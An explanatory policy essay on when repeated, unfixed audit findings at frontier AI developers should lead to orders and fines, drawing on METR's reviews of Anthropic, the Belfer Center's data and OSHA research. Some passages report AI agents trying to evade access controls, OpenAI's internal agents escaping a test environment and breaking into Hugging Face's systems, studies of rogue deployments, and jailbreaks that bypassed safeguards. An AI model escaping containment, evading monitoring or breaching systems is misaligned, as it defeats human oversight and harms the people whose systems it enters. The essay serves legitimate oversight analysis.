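# When repeated, unfixed audit findings at AI developers should lead to binding enforcement

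## What does it mean to escalate an audit finding?

A frontier AI developer is a company, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Laws that single out these companies define them by their revenue and the computing power they use in training. An audit is an independent check of a developer's practices or claims against a stated standard. A finding is a recorded conclusion, with supporting evidence, that a practice, control or claim falls short of that standard. Escalating a finding means responding to it more forcefully than before, usually because the developer has not fixed the fault. The response moves from a recommendation to a warning, then to a legal order, and finally to a penalty.

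*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that auditors should examine an AI developer's whole organisation and not only its models, including its information security, its internal use of AI and how it makes safety decisions. A fault in how a company keeps records or handles alarms can outlast any single model, so the same finding can come up year after year.

### From first record to penalty

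To illustrate the stages of escalation, suppose a developer has published a safety framework, its account of how it assesses and limits severe risks from its models. In it, the company promises to log every attempt by one of its own AI agents to get around an access restriction. In March, an auditor checks forty alerts from the company's monitoring system against the log. Eleven of the alerts concern attempts that a security control blocked, and none of these is in the log. The auditor traces the gap to a setting in the alert software that automatically closes an alert once a block succeeds, so no one on staff sees it.

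The auditor records a finding in which the promise in the framework is the standard, the eleven missing entries are the evidence, and the automatic closure is the underlying fault. The gap could also affect what authorities learn from incident reports, which notify them that a defined safety event has happened. A company can hardly write a good report from an incomplete log. Signatories of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, and include the chain of events and a root-cause analysis, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). A blocked attempt would rarely count as a serious incident, but it may be the first event in the chain that a later report has to reconstruct.

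The auditor then sets a deadline, say ninety days, for remediation, which means correcting the fault behind the finding. Adding the eleven missing entries would not be enough, because the software would go on closing new alerts. The developer also has to respond to the finding. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) proposes private bodies that would check AI systems under public oversight. Under that proposal, a company could either take corrective action or dispute the finding with reasons, and it would have to document what it did and why. The developer in this case might argue that it had only ever used "attempt" to mean a successful one. Suppose instead that it accepts the finding and changes the setting.

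The next step is verification, an independent check that the developer made the correction and that it works. In June the auditor draws a fresh sample, finds the blocked attempts in the log and closes the finding. Under the proposal for verification bodies, the retest would also look for related regressions, or things the correction may have broken elsewhere. Without verification, outsiders have only the company's word that the problem is fixed. This happened in April 2026, when the UK's AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and found a universal jailbreak, a technique that broadly bypasses the model's safeguards. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), OpenAI said it had dealt with the problem, but the institute could not properly test the final configuration.

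The auditor returns to the hypothetical company the following March. The developer has moved its agents to a new platform, where the alert software has the same setting as the old one, so blocked attempts are again missing from the log. This is a repeat finding because the auditor has found the same underlying fault after the developer was told about it and had time to fix it, even though the missing entries are new. It would also be a repeat finding if the developer had never changed the original setting, though a regulator might reasonably judge that more harshly than fixing the fault and letting it return.

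Up to this point the auditor has produced only advisory reports, whose recommendations the developer may lawfully ignore. Going further takes a body with legal authority. Suppose a regulator has that authority and works under a rule that a second finding of the same fault within two years leads to an order. That condition is an escalation trigger, which moves a case from one level of enforcement to the next. The regulator warns the developer and then issues a binding order, which carries a legal penalty for disobedience. The order requires the developer to log all blocked attempts within thirty days and pass an independent test. The developer misses the deadline, and the regulator fines it. Under this design the fine punishes disobedience to the order, so the regulator does not have to prove that the missing entries harmed anyone. Once the developer passes the test, the fines stop and it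 returns to ordinary yearly audits.

### Three duties that are easy to confuse

A law can require a developer to undergo an audit, respond to its findings, or fix the problems it identifies. Legislators can impose any of these requirements without the others.

A duty to undergo an audit only puts the finding on record. Illinois has enacted one for large frontier developers. Under such a duty alone, the company in the example could receive the report about its log, file it and carry on as before. An audit's effect also depends on what it has to cover. New York City passed a law in 2021 requiring audits of AI hiring tools, but its scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behavior much, according to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026).

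A duty to answer forces the company to take a position. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends a similar but voluntary practice, in which the developer publishes a follow-up report listing the recommendations it means to adopt, with a plan, and then reports periodically on its progress. Such answers would fill a gap, since 154 of the 179 significant-risk findings in the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026) had no specific and proportionate company response on the public record. But a company can meet a duty to answer by writing that it disagrees, and leave the log as it was.

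A developer has to fix an audit finding only if it has a duty to, and someone must have the authority to decide what counts as fixed. The duty can come from an order, as in the invented case, or directly from a statute. If a statute had required complete incident logs, the company would have broken it in the first March, and a regulator could have acted without waiting for a repeat finding. Repetition therefore matters most where the standard is only a promise or a guideline, or where the regulator can choose when to use its powers.

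### The enforcement ladder

An enforcement ladder is the set of responses open to a regulator, ordered from mildest to most severe. *Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) presents the best-known version as a pyramid. Its example starts with persuasion, followed by a warning letter, civil fines, criminal prosecution, a temporary shutdown or licence suspension, and finally permanent loss of the licence. The layers narrow towards the top because the regulator should need each one less often than the one below it.

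They recommend moving up and down by tit-for-tat, a strategy that the political scientist John Scholz had brought from game theory into the study of regulation. Scholz modelled the regulator and the firm as players in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side gains by cheating a cooperative partner but both do badly if both cheat. When the same players meet repeatedly, a regulator can do well by cooperating first, punishing when the firm cheats, and forgiving once the firm cooperates again. Under this strategy, the developer with the faulty log gets advice after the first finding, an order after the repeat finding, and routine audits again once it complies.

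Ayres and Braithwaite start with persuasion partly because Braithwaite's fieldwork in nursing homes, coal mines and drug companies showed that managers had mixed motives. Some did costly things because the law required them or because an inspector had convinced them, even where the regulator never prosecuted anybody. Opening with punishment insults such people and leads an industry to organise its legal resistance. It also uses up the regulator's resources, and they remark that a highly punitive mining inspectorate will spend more time in court than in mines.

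Persuasion alone has the opposite weakness, since firms that care only about money will exploit it. Their central claim is therefore that persuasion works better when a credible sanction backs it. The sanction gives a calculating firm a reason to comply and assures a willing firm that its rivals will not get away with cheating. They cite Chester Bowles, who concluded from his time at the US Office of Price Administration in the Second World War that 20 percent of firms would obey any rule unconditionally, 5 percent would try to evade it, and the remaining 75 percent would probably comply, but only if the threat to the dishonest 5 percent was credible. Those figures are an administrator's impressions, not a sound basis for predicting how a handful of AI companies would behave.

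Drawing on work by Langbein and Kerwin, they also note that a firm may refuse to comply even when the eventual penalty would cost more than complying, because delay postpones the expense and bargaining may win concessions. An escalation ladder removes these gains if each refusal brings a heavier response. In the invented case, the developer has a reason to wait if it risks nothing by leaving its log unchanged until the next audit.

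The regulator also needs a record that carries over from one audit to the next, because without one every repeat finding looks like a first offence. The Australian nursing-home inspectors in the book negotiated action plans with each home, made follow-up visits over the next month or two, and then stayed away for a year or two. For repeated encounters like these, Ayres and Braithwaite borrow the political precept "Forgive but never forget", by which the regulator drops its grudge when a new round begins but keeps what it learned in the last one.

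Ayres and Braithwaite's boldest claim is that regulators with more severe sanctions available will punish less, because firms cooperate early when they know how far the regulator can go. The evidence in their book is thin. A study of 96 Australian agencies identified a group that hardly ever used its enormous powers. This pattern fits the theory but does not test it, and Ayres and Braithwaite concede that the data could not show how well those agencies met their goals.

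The standard criticism is that real regulators often lack sanctions of intermediate severity. Ayres and Braithwaite themselves recognised that an agency whose only effective power is to take a television station off the air cannot use that power for ordinary offences, and that the station knows this. Similarly, a regulator that could only ban a model from the market could not use that power over some missing log entries. *Really Responsive Regulation* (Baldwin and Black, 2008) reports that British courts often imposed fines too low to deter a calculating offender, while some sanctions, such as revoking a major utility's licence, were so severe that even the threat was not believable.

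Baldwin and Black collect other objections. When a risk could be catastrophic, escalating one step at a time may be too slow, and the regulator may have to start with one of the harshest sanctions. Returning to milder measures can be hard once punishment has soured relations. They also cite the legal scholar Karen Yeung's objection that if the response depends on how cooperative the firm is, a stubborn firm with a trivial fault may fare worse than a cooperative one that has done serious damage. The catastrophic-risk objection matters most for AI developers. A gap in a log can wait ninety days for a correction, but a fault that lets outsiders steal a dangerous model probably cannot, so an escalation system for this industry would need a way to skip steps.

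### Who examines frontier AI developers

Non-profit evaluators carry out some of the closest examinations of AI developers. In March 2026, a staff member of METR, which tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. That summer, METR and another non-profit, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how internal models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Charnock and colleagues describe both visits and note that the investigators at OpenAI could not query the model involved.

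Governments have their own examiners. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes the mission of Britain's AI Security Institute as equipping governments with an empirical understanding of how safe AI systems are, which is a mandate to inform. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation does similar testing in the United States. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, ran covert tests of Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT in spring 2026 and got past the safeguards of each in under 12 hours. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reports that the four companies sent written responses.

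Commercial firms sell testing. Clients of Irregular, a security-testing company in Tel Aviv, include OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, according to EDRM's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment configuration and evidence* (2026). Such a firm depends on income from the companies it tests.

Much of this work is evaluation, which measures what a model can do or how it behaves, and only some of it is auditing in the strict sense. There is no agreed standard yet for a rigorous AI audit, as Krywko (2026) points out in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, so an examiner often has little to hold a company to except its own safety framework. Developers also control much of the process. When they give outsiders non-public information, they usually do so under individually negotiated contracts, and Brundage and colleagues find that developers can substantially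 influence the timing, scope and publication of the results.

Most of these examiners have no power to order anything. When they speak of escalating a concern, they generally mean taking it to someone more senior. Charnock and colleagues propose taking serious or unresolved concerns to the developer's board or a similar body, such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. As the practice matures, they would also have concerns go to a government body if the company's own governance has failed. A board can tell the company's staff to repair the log. If it chooses not to, an evaluator without legal powers can publish the finding again, as far as its contract allows.

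## What have AI developers done about outside findings so far?

An evaluator without legal powers can publish a finding and hope that the company acts on it. In the Belfer Center study, Stephen Casper, Kunal Singh, Max Kamachee and Jonas Raedler tried to count how often companies visibly act on findings. They collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026, and identified 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models. They then looked for public evidence that companies or policymakers had responded to the worrying ones.

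The researchers first identified 211 adverse findings that rested on empirical evidence, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and pointed to a credible safety hazard of a kind that developers' own safety frameworks recognise. A test showing that a named model gives real help to someone planning a biological attack would presumably qualify, while a measurement of how well models summarise contracts would not. Because the hazards come from the companies' frameworks, a developer would find it hard to argue that the evaluators had invented the standard. The researchers then applied criteria for significant risk that they had set in advance, and 179 of the 211 findings met them.

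A company's response counted as adequate only if it was specific and proportionate. The company had to publicly document a particular mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and explicitly attribute it to the finding. Of the 179 findings, 154 (86 percent) had no adequate response. These would include any finding that a company answered only with a general assurance that it takes the risk seriously, or with a fix that the researchers judged too small for the problem.

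Governments did little more. The researchers documented some uptake by policymakers for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, about one in five, and binding action in only one case. They also compared the evaluators' position with that of oversight bodies for food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and concluded that formal mechanisms for response, remediation and follow-up could make AI companies respond more consistently. That conclusion comes from the comparison. The count covers a period when hardly anyone could compel a response, so it cannot show how much difference compulsion would make.

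### Fixes that leave no public trace

The main weakness of the 86 percent figure is that the study counts a fix as no response if the company did not publish it, or published it without crediting the evaluator. Companies have ordinary reasons to stay quiet. Describing a new safeguard in detail can help people defeat it, and many fixes probably arrive with the next model as routine work that nobody traces to a particular report.

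If all 25 documented responses worked, companies would still need to have silently fixed at least 65 of the other 154 findings, or 42 percent, to have fixed more than half of the 179. That is a lot of unpublicised repair, but the headline figures don't rule it out. If companies silently fixed a tenth of the 154, about 139 findings would remain open. The study is therefore good evidence of what companies disclose, but much weaker evidence of what they repair.

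The figure may also be somewhat too high because the researchers included reports up to August 2026 and published in November, so developers had only a few months to respond to the newest findings. A count that gave every developer the same period, say a year, would be fairer.

Other errors have the opposite effect, making developers look more responsive than they are. A documented mitigation counts as a response even if nobody has checked that it works. OpenAI, for example, announced a fix for the GPT-5.5 jailbreak that the original tester could not properly confirm. The pool of findings may also be too small, because companies have considerable control over what evaluators test and publish. If a developer keeps an embarrassing result out of a published report, the result is missing from the 1,120 findings and the developer's failure to act on it is missing from the 154.

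The missing information makes it harder to decide whether to escalate, because an outsider looking at one of the 154 findings cannot tell whether the developer fixed the fault without saying so or neglected it. The headline figures also do not show how many of the findings were repeats. Seeing whether a concern comes back requires following a single company through successive reviews.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic on automated research

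Anthropic is the best-documented case because METR has reviewed it several times. The company publishes risk reports in which it argues that its models pose a low risk of catastrophe. The first outside review was METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), which covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. METR (2026) then reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6 and published two documents, one on the 11 February text and one on the 3 March revision. Publishing both let readers see what changed after the first review.

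The concern about automated research arose from a separate, broader risk report that Anthropic issued in February 2026. In it, Anthropic argued that there was a very low risk of Opus 4.6, or any of its less capable models, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. Safety researchers worry that an AI able to automate research might help build its own successor, and that progress could then become too fast for people to check each new model. Most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work had become too easy to be informative, so the company relied mainly on surveying 16 staff members about whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools.

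In May 2026, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Some of its objections concerned Anthropic's staff survey, in which the lowest probability option was "unlikely", defined as less than 50 percent. An employee who thought the chance was 40 percent would have given the same answer as one who thought it was zero. The survey's title and wording also suggested that its purpose was to rule out the capability. METR had found in its own experiments that software developers judge AI's effect on their work poorly, and it doubted that Anthropic's staff would do much better.

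METR's more basic objection was that Anthropic had asked only whether AI could fully automate research. METR gave the example of AI systems that write all the code, run the experiments and analyse the results while people still choose the overall direction. Research would not be fully automated in that case, but models could still improve much faster than before. The danger Anthropic had described therefore remained possible even if full automation was ruled out.

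METR also found a clear error in Anthropic's statement that none of the survey's 16 participants believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold. Five had at first given other answers. When Anthropic followed up, one of the five never directly answered the question, and Anthropic counted this as a no.

METR's criticisms were of the argument in Anthropic's risk report, and it graded none of them as critical. It agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, because its own tests and months of public use supported that conclusion. METR said it would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone. A regulator acting on this finding would have had grounds to demand a better risk report, but no obvious grounds to restrict the model.

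#### What changed by August

METR and Anthropic corresponded about the review before METR published it. METR received Anthropic's supporting material on 6 March, sent a list of disagreements on 25 March and a draft on 14 April, and delivered two versions of its review on 27 April. METR assessed the risk report as it stood in one version, and in the other assumed that Anthropic would make certain corrections, including a clear statement that one respondent had never answered the question. METR therefore dropped one significant issue and one minor issue from the second version. Four significant issues remained, including the one about partial acceleration.

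By August, Anthropic had dealt with that objection in substance. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, lists a new threshold for the automation of AI research among the changes since February. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that the threshold is reached when AI speeds up the company's research enough to produce two years of progress in one. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) A laboratory could reach that threshold with people still directing every project, so it covers the case that the February report had missed.

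The change came after METR's criticism, but that does not prove the criticism caused it. The Belfer Center's method could easily miss a useful response like this one, because a new threshold in a risk report is neither a change to a model nor a new safeguard, and it would count only with an explicit credit to METR.

#### What METR found in November

METR returned to the same section in November with its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). The reviewers agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low. But they thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, contrary to what Anthropic had told the public.

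The disagreement was over a very small difference. In its public report, Anthropic acknowledged a large speed-up from AI but put it below a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the confidential text that METR read was less certain. In that text, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered that figure more likely too high than too low, but still thought a speed-up above two was plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

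Anthropic's statement may still have been literally true, but the uncertainty in such estimates is much larger than the gap between 1.97 and 2. METR's own later analysis of benchmark scores put the rate of progress since October 2025 at about 1.9 times the earlier rate, with results from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable assumptions. Rodriguez reports an objection from the philosopher Toby Ord, who attributes part of the jump to one unusually large training run and estimates about 1.4. This uncertainty is also the best argument for METR's complaint, because a company should not tell the public without qualification that it is below the threshold when the evidence is too imprecise to distinguish 1.97 from 2.

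#### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic's control over METR's publications and its use of that control both changed during the year. For the May review, Anthropic could redact sensitive information or veto publication, and it did neither. It had the same rights over *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which examined a different part of the August report. Anthropic again redacted nothing, but these reviewers had worked only from the company's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight.

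In November, alongside its review of the August report, METR published a much deeper study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which it spent about 11 weeks examining internal data. According to thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training and computing, and internal surveys, and held about 15 interviews with key staff. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

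METR could state its main conclusions freely, and it kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on it. Readers can therefore learn that METR believes Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but they cannot check most of the reasoning. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety framework, accepted this limitation. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster.

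The company's reason for the redactions is serious, because publishing how to make faster progress could increase the risk that METR was trying to measure. But only the company could assess that reason. METR could describe the redactions but not overrule them. A regulator with access to the full text could judge whether each one was necessary.

#### Is this a repeat finding?

On 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic amended its S-1, the document a company files with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public. Anthropic stated that it had now met its threshold for AI-accelerated research. It based this on the models it expected to build next and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models, so it did not concede that its August statement had been wrong. Its framework calls for stronger protection against theft and closer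 monitoring of its own AI development by the time it reaches this threshold. Rodriguez notes that Anthropic announced no particular measures in the filing and said only that it was evaluating the implications.

An auditor should record METR's November criticism of Anthropic as a new finding, not a repeat, even though it concerns the same risk and the same section of the report as the May criticism. In May, METR objected that Anthropic had looked only at full automation. Anthropic had received METR's objections in March, so it had time to act before publishing its next report in August, and by then it was measuring partial acceleration too. In November, METR objected to how Anthropic had interpreted and described that measurement.

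The survey error is a closer match. In February Anthropic reported that no participant thought the threshold had been met, although one had not answered. In August it reported that its speed-up was below 2x, although it had acknowledged in its private text that the figure might be higher. Both times, the public wording was firmer than the evidence behind it. If METR had described the fault in May as a tendency to overstate reassuring evidence, it could fairly have called the August wording a recurrence. Instead it described a single miscounted answer, which Anthropic was expected to correct. Whether a later problem counts as a repeat can therefore depend on how broadly the auditor worded the first finding.

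Anthropic had one of its own models, Mythos 5, review the August report's section on misalignment, the risk that a model acts against its developers' intentions. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the review called the section largely faithful but one part of it "more reassuring than the full record supports". Anthropic accepted the criticism as fair and said it would have been worth addressing in more detail given more time, but published the section anyway. This is weaker evidence for the broader fault, because a review by a company's own AI is hardly independent and should not count as an outside finding. Still, it shows that no rule prevented a developer from publishing before it had fully addressed a fault it acknowledged.

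### Two failures on Anthropic's contractor platforms

The August report also disclosed two safety failures in the same part of Anthropic's operations. The company has outside contractors converse with its models and rate their answers, and it trains later models on the results. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on the platforms these contractors used. About 50,000 people had access and generated roughly 133 million exchanges. The fault also turned off the logging of suspicious conversations, so nobody could find them later without searching the raw transcripts.

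Anthropic used another of its models to search the transcripts, and the search flagged 1,197 as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams. All but 62 of the other 440 came from exercises in which contractors deliberately tested the models' limits. Staff read those 62 and a random 30 of the exercise transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a few conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses. The company considered it very unlikely that the gap had increased real-world risk. It also raised its February assessment of the risk its models posed at that time from "very low" to "low", because the earlier report had not considered the contractor platforms.

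An outside tip revealed the second failure in April 2026. A few contractors had gained access to models beyond their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable. The access lasted several weeks, and for about two of them it included Mythos Preview without the biological filters. The Next Web reports that Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it and closed the route the same day. Nobody took the model's weights (the numerical values that make it up) or reached customer data.

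Both failures occurred on Anthropic's contractor platforms, but they are not a repeat finding. The first left filters off, while the second gave people access they should not have had. Anthropic ended both in April 2026, so there is no sign that it learned of one, had a fair chance to correct it, and then let the other happen. Both probably arose because the company had not treated its contractor platforms as a source of risk. An auditor could record that as the underlying fault, which would make a third failure on those platforms much harder to excuse. Anthropic wrote that the discovery made it more likely that similar problems existed elsewhere without its knowledge.

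The dates also bear on the Belfer Center's figures. Anthropic closed the second gap within a day and disclosed it publicly about four months later. A search of the public record in June would have found neither the fault nor the fix. Developers do sometimes make repairs without announcing them, at least when a fault is urgent and easy to correct. The delay in disclosure also kept the filter failure, which had lasted eleven months, out of public view.

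Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an outside review of the company's risk reports. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi notes that the Trust had not done so for the August report and argues that it should at least do so next time. METR later reviewed parts of the August report under its own arrangements with Anthropic.

### What outside inquiries leave out

Even a thorough outside inquiry may produce no findings about remediation. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. Because the incident arose inside the company, Charnock and colleagues treat it as the leading example of a risk that outsiders miss when they only test models before release. METR and Redwood Research then sent three people to OpenAI for the six-day visit described earlier. The three concentrated on the agents' behaviour between 7 and 13 July, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation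 of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

The outside investigation's scope excluded earlier incidents from training, a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, OpenAI's investigation process and its planned remediation. The investigators had six days, and a narrow inquiry into how the agents behaved may have been the best use of that time. But because of these exclusions, they could not establish whether the company had seen the same fault before or whether its planned corrections would prevent another attack. If something similar happens again, an auditor will have an independent account of the first incident but no outside assessment of OpenAI's corrections.

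Improvement can follow outside testing. For example, OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes wider internal monitoring than METR found when it began testing the company's system.

The broadest outside assessment so far also depended on the companies' continued consent. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and told it how they used and monitored AI internally. METR examined whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that in early 2026 the agents plausibly could start a small one but could not make it hard to shut down.

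The terms gave METR more independence than earlier agreements had. The companies could not veto the final report, and METR sent them a draft a week before publication as a courtesy. But they could remove or anonymise non-public information about themselves, and METR noted these changes only where it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. Any company could also have left without public notice before it approved the use of its information.

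These terms make it harder to follow a finding from one assessment to the next. The Belfer Center's researchers could track an adverse finding only if it concerned an identifiable model or developer, so they would have had to leave out a weakness that METR attributed to an unnamed participant. A regulator trying to establish a repeat finding would have the same problem. Letting companies withdraw silently is worse, because a company that expected a bad result could have withdrawn and left no sign that it had taken part.

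METR acknowledged that its judgement was affected by its need to keep good relations with the companies, which it depends on for access. It set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions and avoided inviting comparisons between companies on safety. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that it could not solidly defend and that had little bearing on its main assessment. METR stands by its conclusions, and leaving out claims it could not defend is ordinary good practice. The lack of comparisons is a greater loss, because outside readers cannot tell from the report which of the four companies most needs a second visit. METR tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026, and it wants future assessments to have clearer standards for what companies must disclose to the assessor and to the public.

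## Do monitors who can only advise get problems fixed?

The AI industry's record cannot show how much difference forcing companies to fix problems makes, but other fields have longer records. Economists have tracked factories after inspections with and without fines, and paper mills after regulators punished a neighbouring mill. Coroners, accident investigators and government auditors have spent decades giving advice they had no power to enforce.

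### Workplace inspections with and without penalties

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator, inspects employers and fines them for violations. *A new estimate of the impact of OSHA inspections on manufacturing injury* (Haviland, Burns and colleagues, 2012) used workers' compensation and employment records from 1998 to 2005 to calculate how often injuries kept people off work at Pennsylvania manufacturers with a single site and more than ten employees. These injuries fell by an average of 19 to 24 percent a year in the two years after an inspection that ended in a penalty, but inspections without penalties had no such effect.

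The study did not compare a fine with advice about the same fault, so it does not show that firms ignore advice. OSHA must fine an employer for any violation it classes as serious, according to *The re-occurrence of violations in occupational safety and health administration inspections*, by Mendeloff, Gray and colleagues. When an inspection ended without a penalty, it was therefore usually because the inspector had found nothing serious, and the factory had less to correct.

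The effect of penalties has also varied widely over time. Gray and Mendeloff (2005), in *The Declining Effects of OSHA Inspections on Manufacturing Injuries, 1979–1998*, estimated that an inspection with a penalty cut injuries by about 19 percent in 1979–85, 11 percent in 1987–91, and 1 percent in 1992–98. The last estimate was statistically indistinguishable from zero. They could not fully explain the decline, and the later Pennsylvania figure may not hold in other periods.

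Reviews of the wider literature still support penalties. *A systematic literature review of the effectiveness of occupational health and safety* (Tompa, Kalcevich and colleagues, 2016) covered 43 studies, selected from 11,947 references. It found strong evidence that inspections with citations or penalties reduce injuries, and moderate evidence that inspections without penalties do not, according to a summary by Tompa's employer, the Institute for Work & Health. It found no evidence that advisory visits had an effect, though Tompa said that more intensive advice than the studies covered might work. The chance of an inspection was also less effective than an actual penalty.

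#### The California experiment

One well-designed study seems to contradict this, because it found a benefit from inspection itself. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 workplaces that California's regulator had randomly chosen to inspect with 409 similar workplaces that were eligible but not chosen. Over the following four years, injury claims at the inspected workplaces fell by 9.4 percent relative to the others, as the trade publication ISHN reported. In testimony to Congress, Levine (2012) added that workers' compensation costs were 26 percent lower and that the researchers had detected no harm to employment, sales or credit ratings.

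Random selection makes this estimate more reliable than the Pennsylvania one, since the workplaces were not inspected because somebody had complained or been hurt. But Levine and his co-authors compared inspection with no inspection. Their average combines visits that ended in a fine with visits that did not, and every inspector had legal authority.

The two results are compatible because an average benefit from inspection can come entirely from the inspections that end in penalties. Suppose an inspection with a penalty cuts injuries by 21 percent and an inspection without one has no effect. If 45 percent of the California inspections had ended in penalties, the average reduction would have been about 9.4 percent. The 45 percent share is an assumption for illustration, and the two studies covered different states and lengths of time.

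The effect of an inspection could also come partly from the visit itself. Mendeloff (2005) tested the idea that an inspection is a "behavioral shock" that makes managers more attentive to safety in general. Citing a particular standard reduced the injuries that the standard was meant to prevent, but inspections also reduced a wider range of injuries. If managers respond to scrutiny this way, an outside reviewer might do some good without imposing a fine. But all these inspectors could impose fines, so the research cannot show whether managers would be as attentive to a reviewer who couldn't.

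The most recent overview is *Scoping review on the effect of labour inspections on occupational health* (Schubert, Bolm-Audorff and colleagues, 2026). It pooled 12 studies and estimated that inspected workplaces had a 25 percent lower risk of injury (95 percent confidence interval 3 to 43 percent). The studies differed so much that the average means little by itself, and three of them looked only at inspections with penalties. The review also describes studies in which inspections with orders had more effect than inspections without them. Schubert and colleagues warn against generalising from those studies, because some inspectors may issue orders only to firms that have already ignored a letter.

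Their review is more favorable to advice than Tompa's. In two studies, inspections followed by a consultation session for managers increased the adoption of safety measures more than inspections alone did. Both studies tested advice combined with an inspection, not an adviser in place of an inspector.

#### Do the corrections last?

Official figures suggest that employers nearly always fix what OSHA cites. Mendeloff and colleagues counted 942,193 violations at manufacturers from 1992 to 2012 in the 29 states where federal OSHA enforces the rules. OSHA labelled only 1.5 percent of them as repeats and about 0.4 percent as failures to correct an earlier violation. Employers must post the citation near the hazard, with a deadline for the repair, and then report to OSHA that they have made it. Firms that do not report are prime candidates for another visit.

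But OSHA can record a repeat only if an inspector goes back, looks in the right place and cites the same standard. Only 4.4 percent of inspections were follow-up visits. About 15 percent of those found at least one repeat violation, compared with 2 percent of the inspections that OSHA had planned in advance. The 15 percent figure is too high for firms in general, because many follow-ups went to employers that had failed to report a repair. Still, the official rate is low partly because OSHA seldom went back to check.

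An inspector's training also affects which violations are found. Specialists in health hazards cite most violations of health standards, and a safety specialist who visits the same plant may miss them. Mendeloff and colleagues followed plants for ten years after 23,499 inspections and compared each inspection with later ones of the same type, health or safety. For some standards, they found that plants broke the same rule again considerably more often than the official figures implied. An AI developer could likewise look more reliable than it is if one auditor tested its security and the next tested only its models.

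### Fines, orders and pollution

Water pollution data show more clearly what fines add, because large US paper mills must report their discharges every month, even without an inspection. *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance* (Shimshack and Ward, 2005) covers 217 mills under 23 regulatory authorities between 1988 and 1996. The mills committed 423 violations in that period, and the authorities imposed 24 fines, averaging $48,000.

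In the year after a regulator fined one mill, the probability of a violation fell by about two-thirds across all the mills in the state. The reduction common to every mill was about 64 percent, and including the extra effect on the fined mill raised it only to 67 percent. Shimshack and Ward conclude that managers saw what happened to other mills and revised their view of how strict the regulator was. The common reduction shrank to about 27 percent in the second year, so a regulator could not rely on one fine for long.

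A study of mills detected no effect of non-monetary sanctions on compliance. These sanctions were formal administrative orders, formal notices of noncompliance and consent orders, which are all much stronger than advice, so the result doesn't show whether advice works. It does suggest that we shouldn't expect an order to work merely because it is binding.

That conclusion is tentative because the data included only 44 such actions, which may be too few to reveal a modest effect. The study also relied on the mills' own reports, although Shimshack and Ward found no sign that mills reported differently when an inspector was present. And they measured the effect of one more order in states where mills already knew that fines were possible. Even if an order changes little on its own, it may still be a necessary legal step before a fine.

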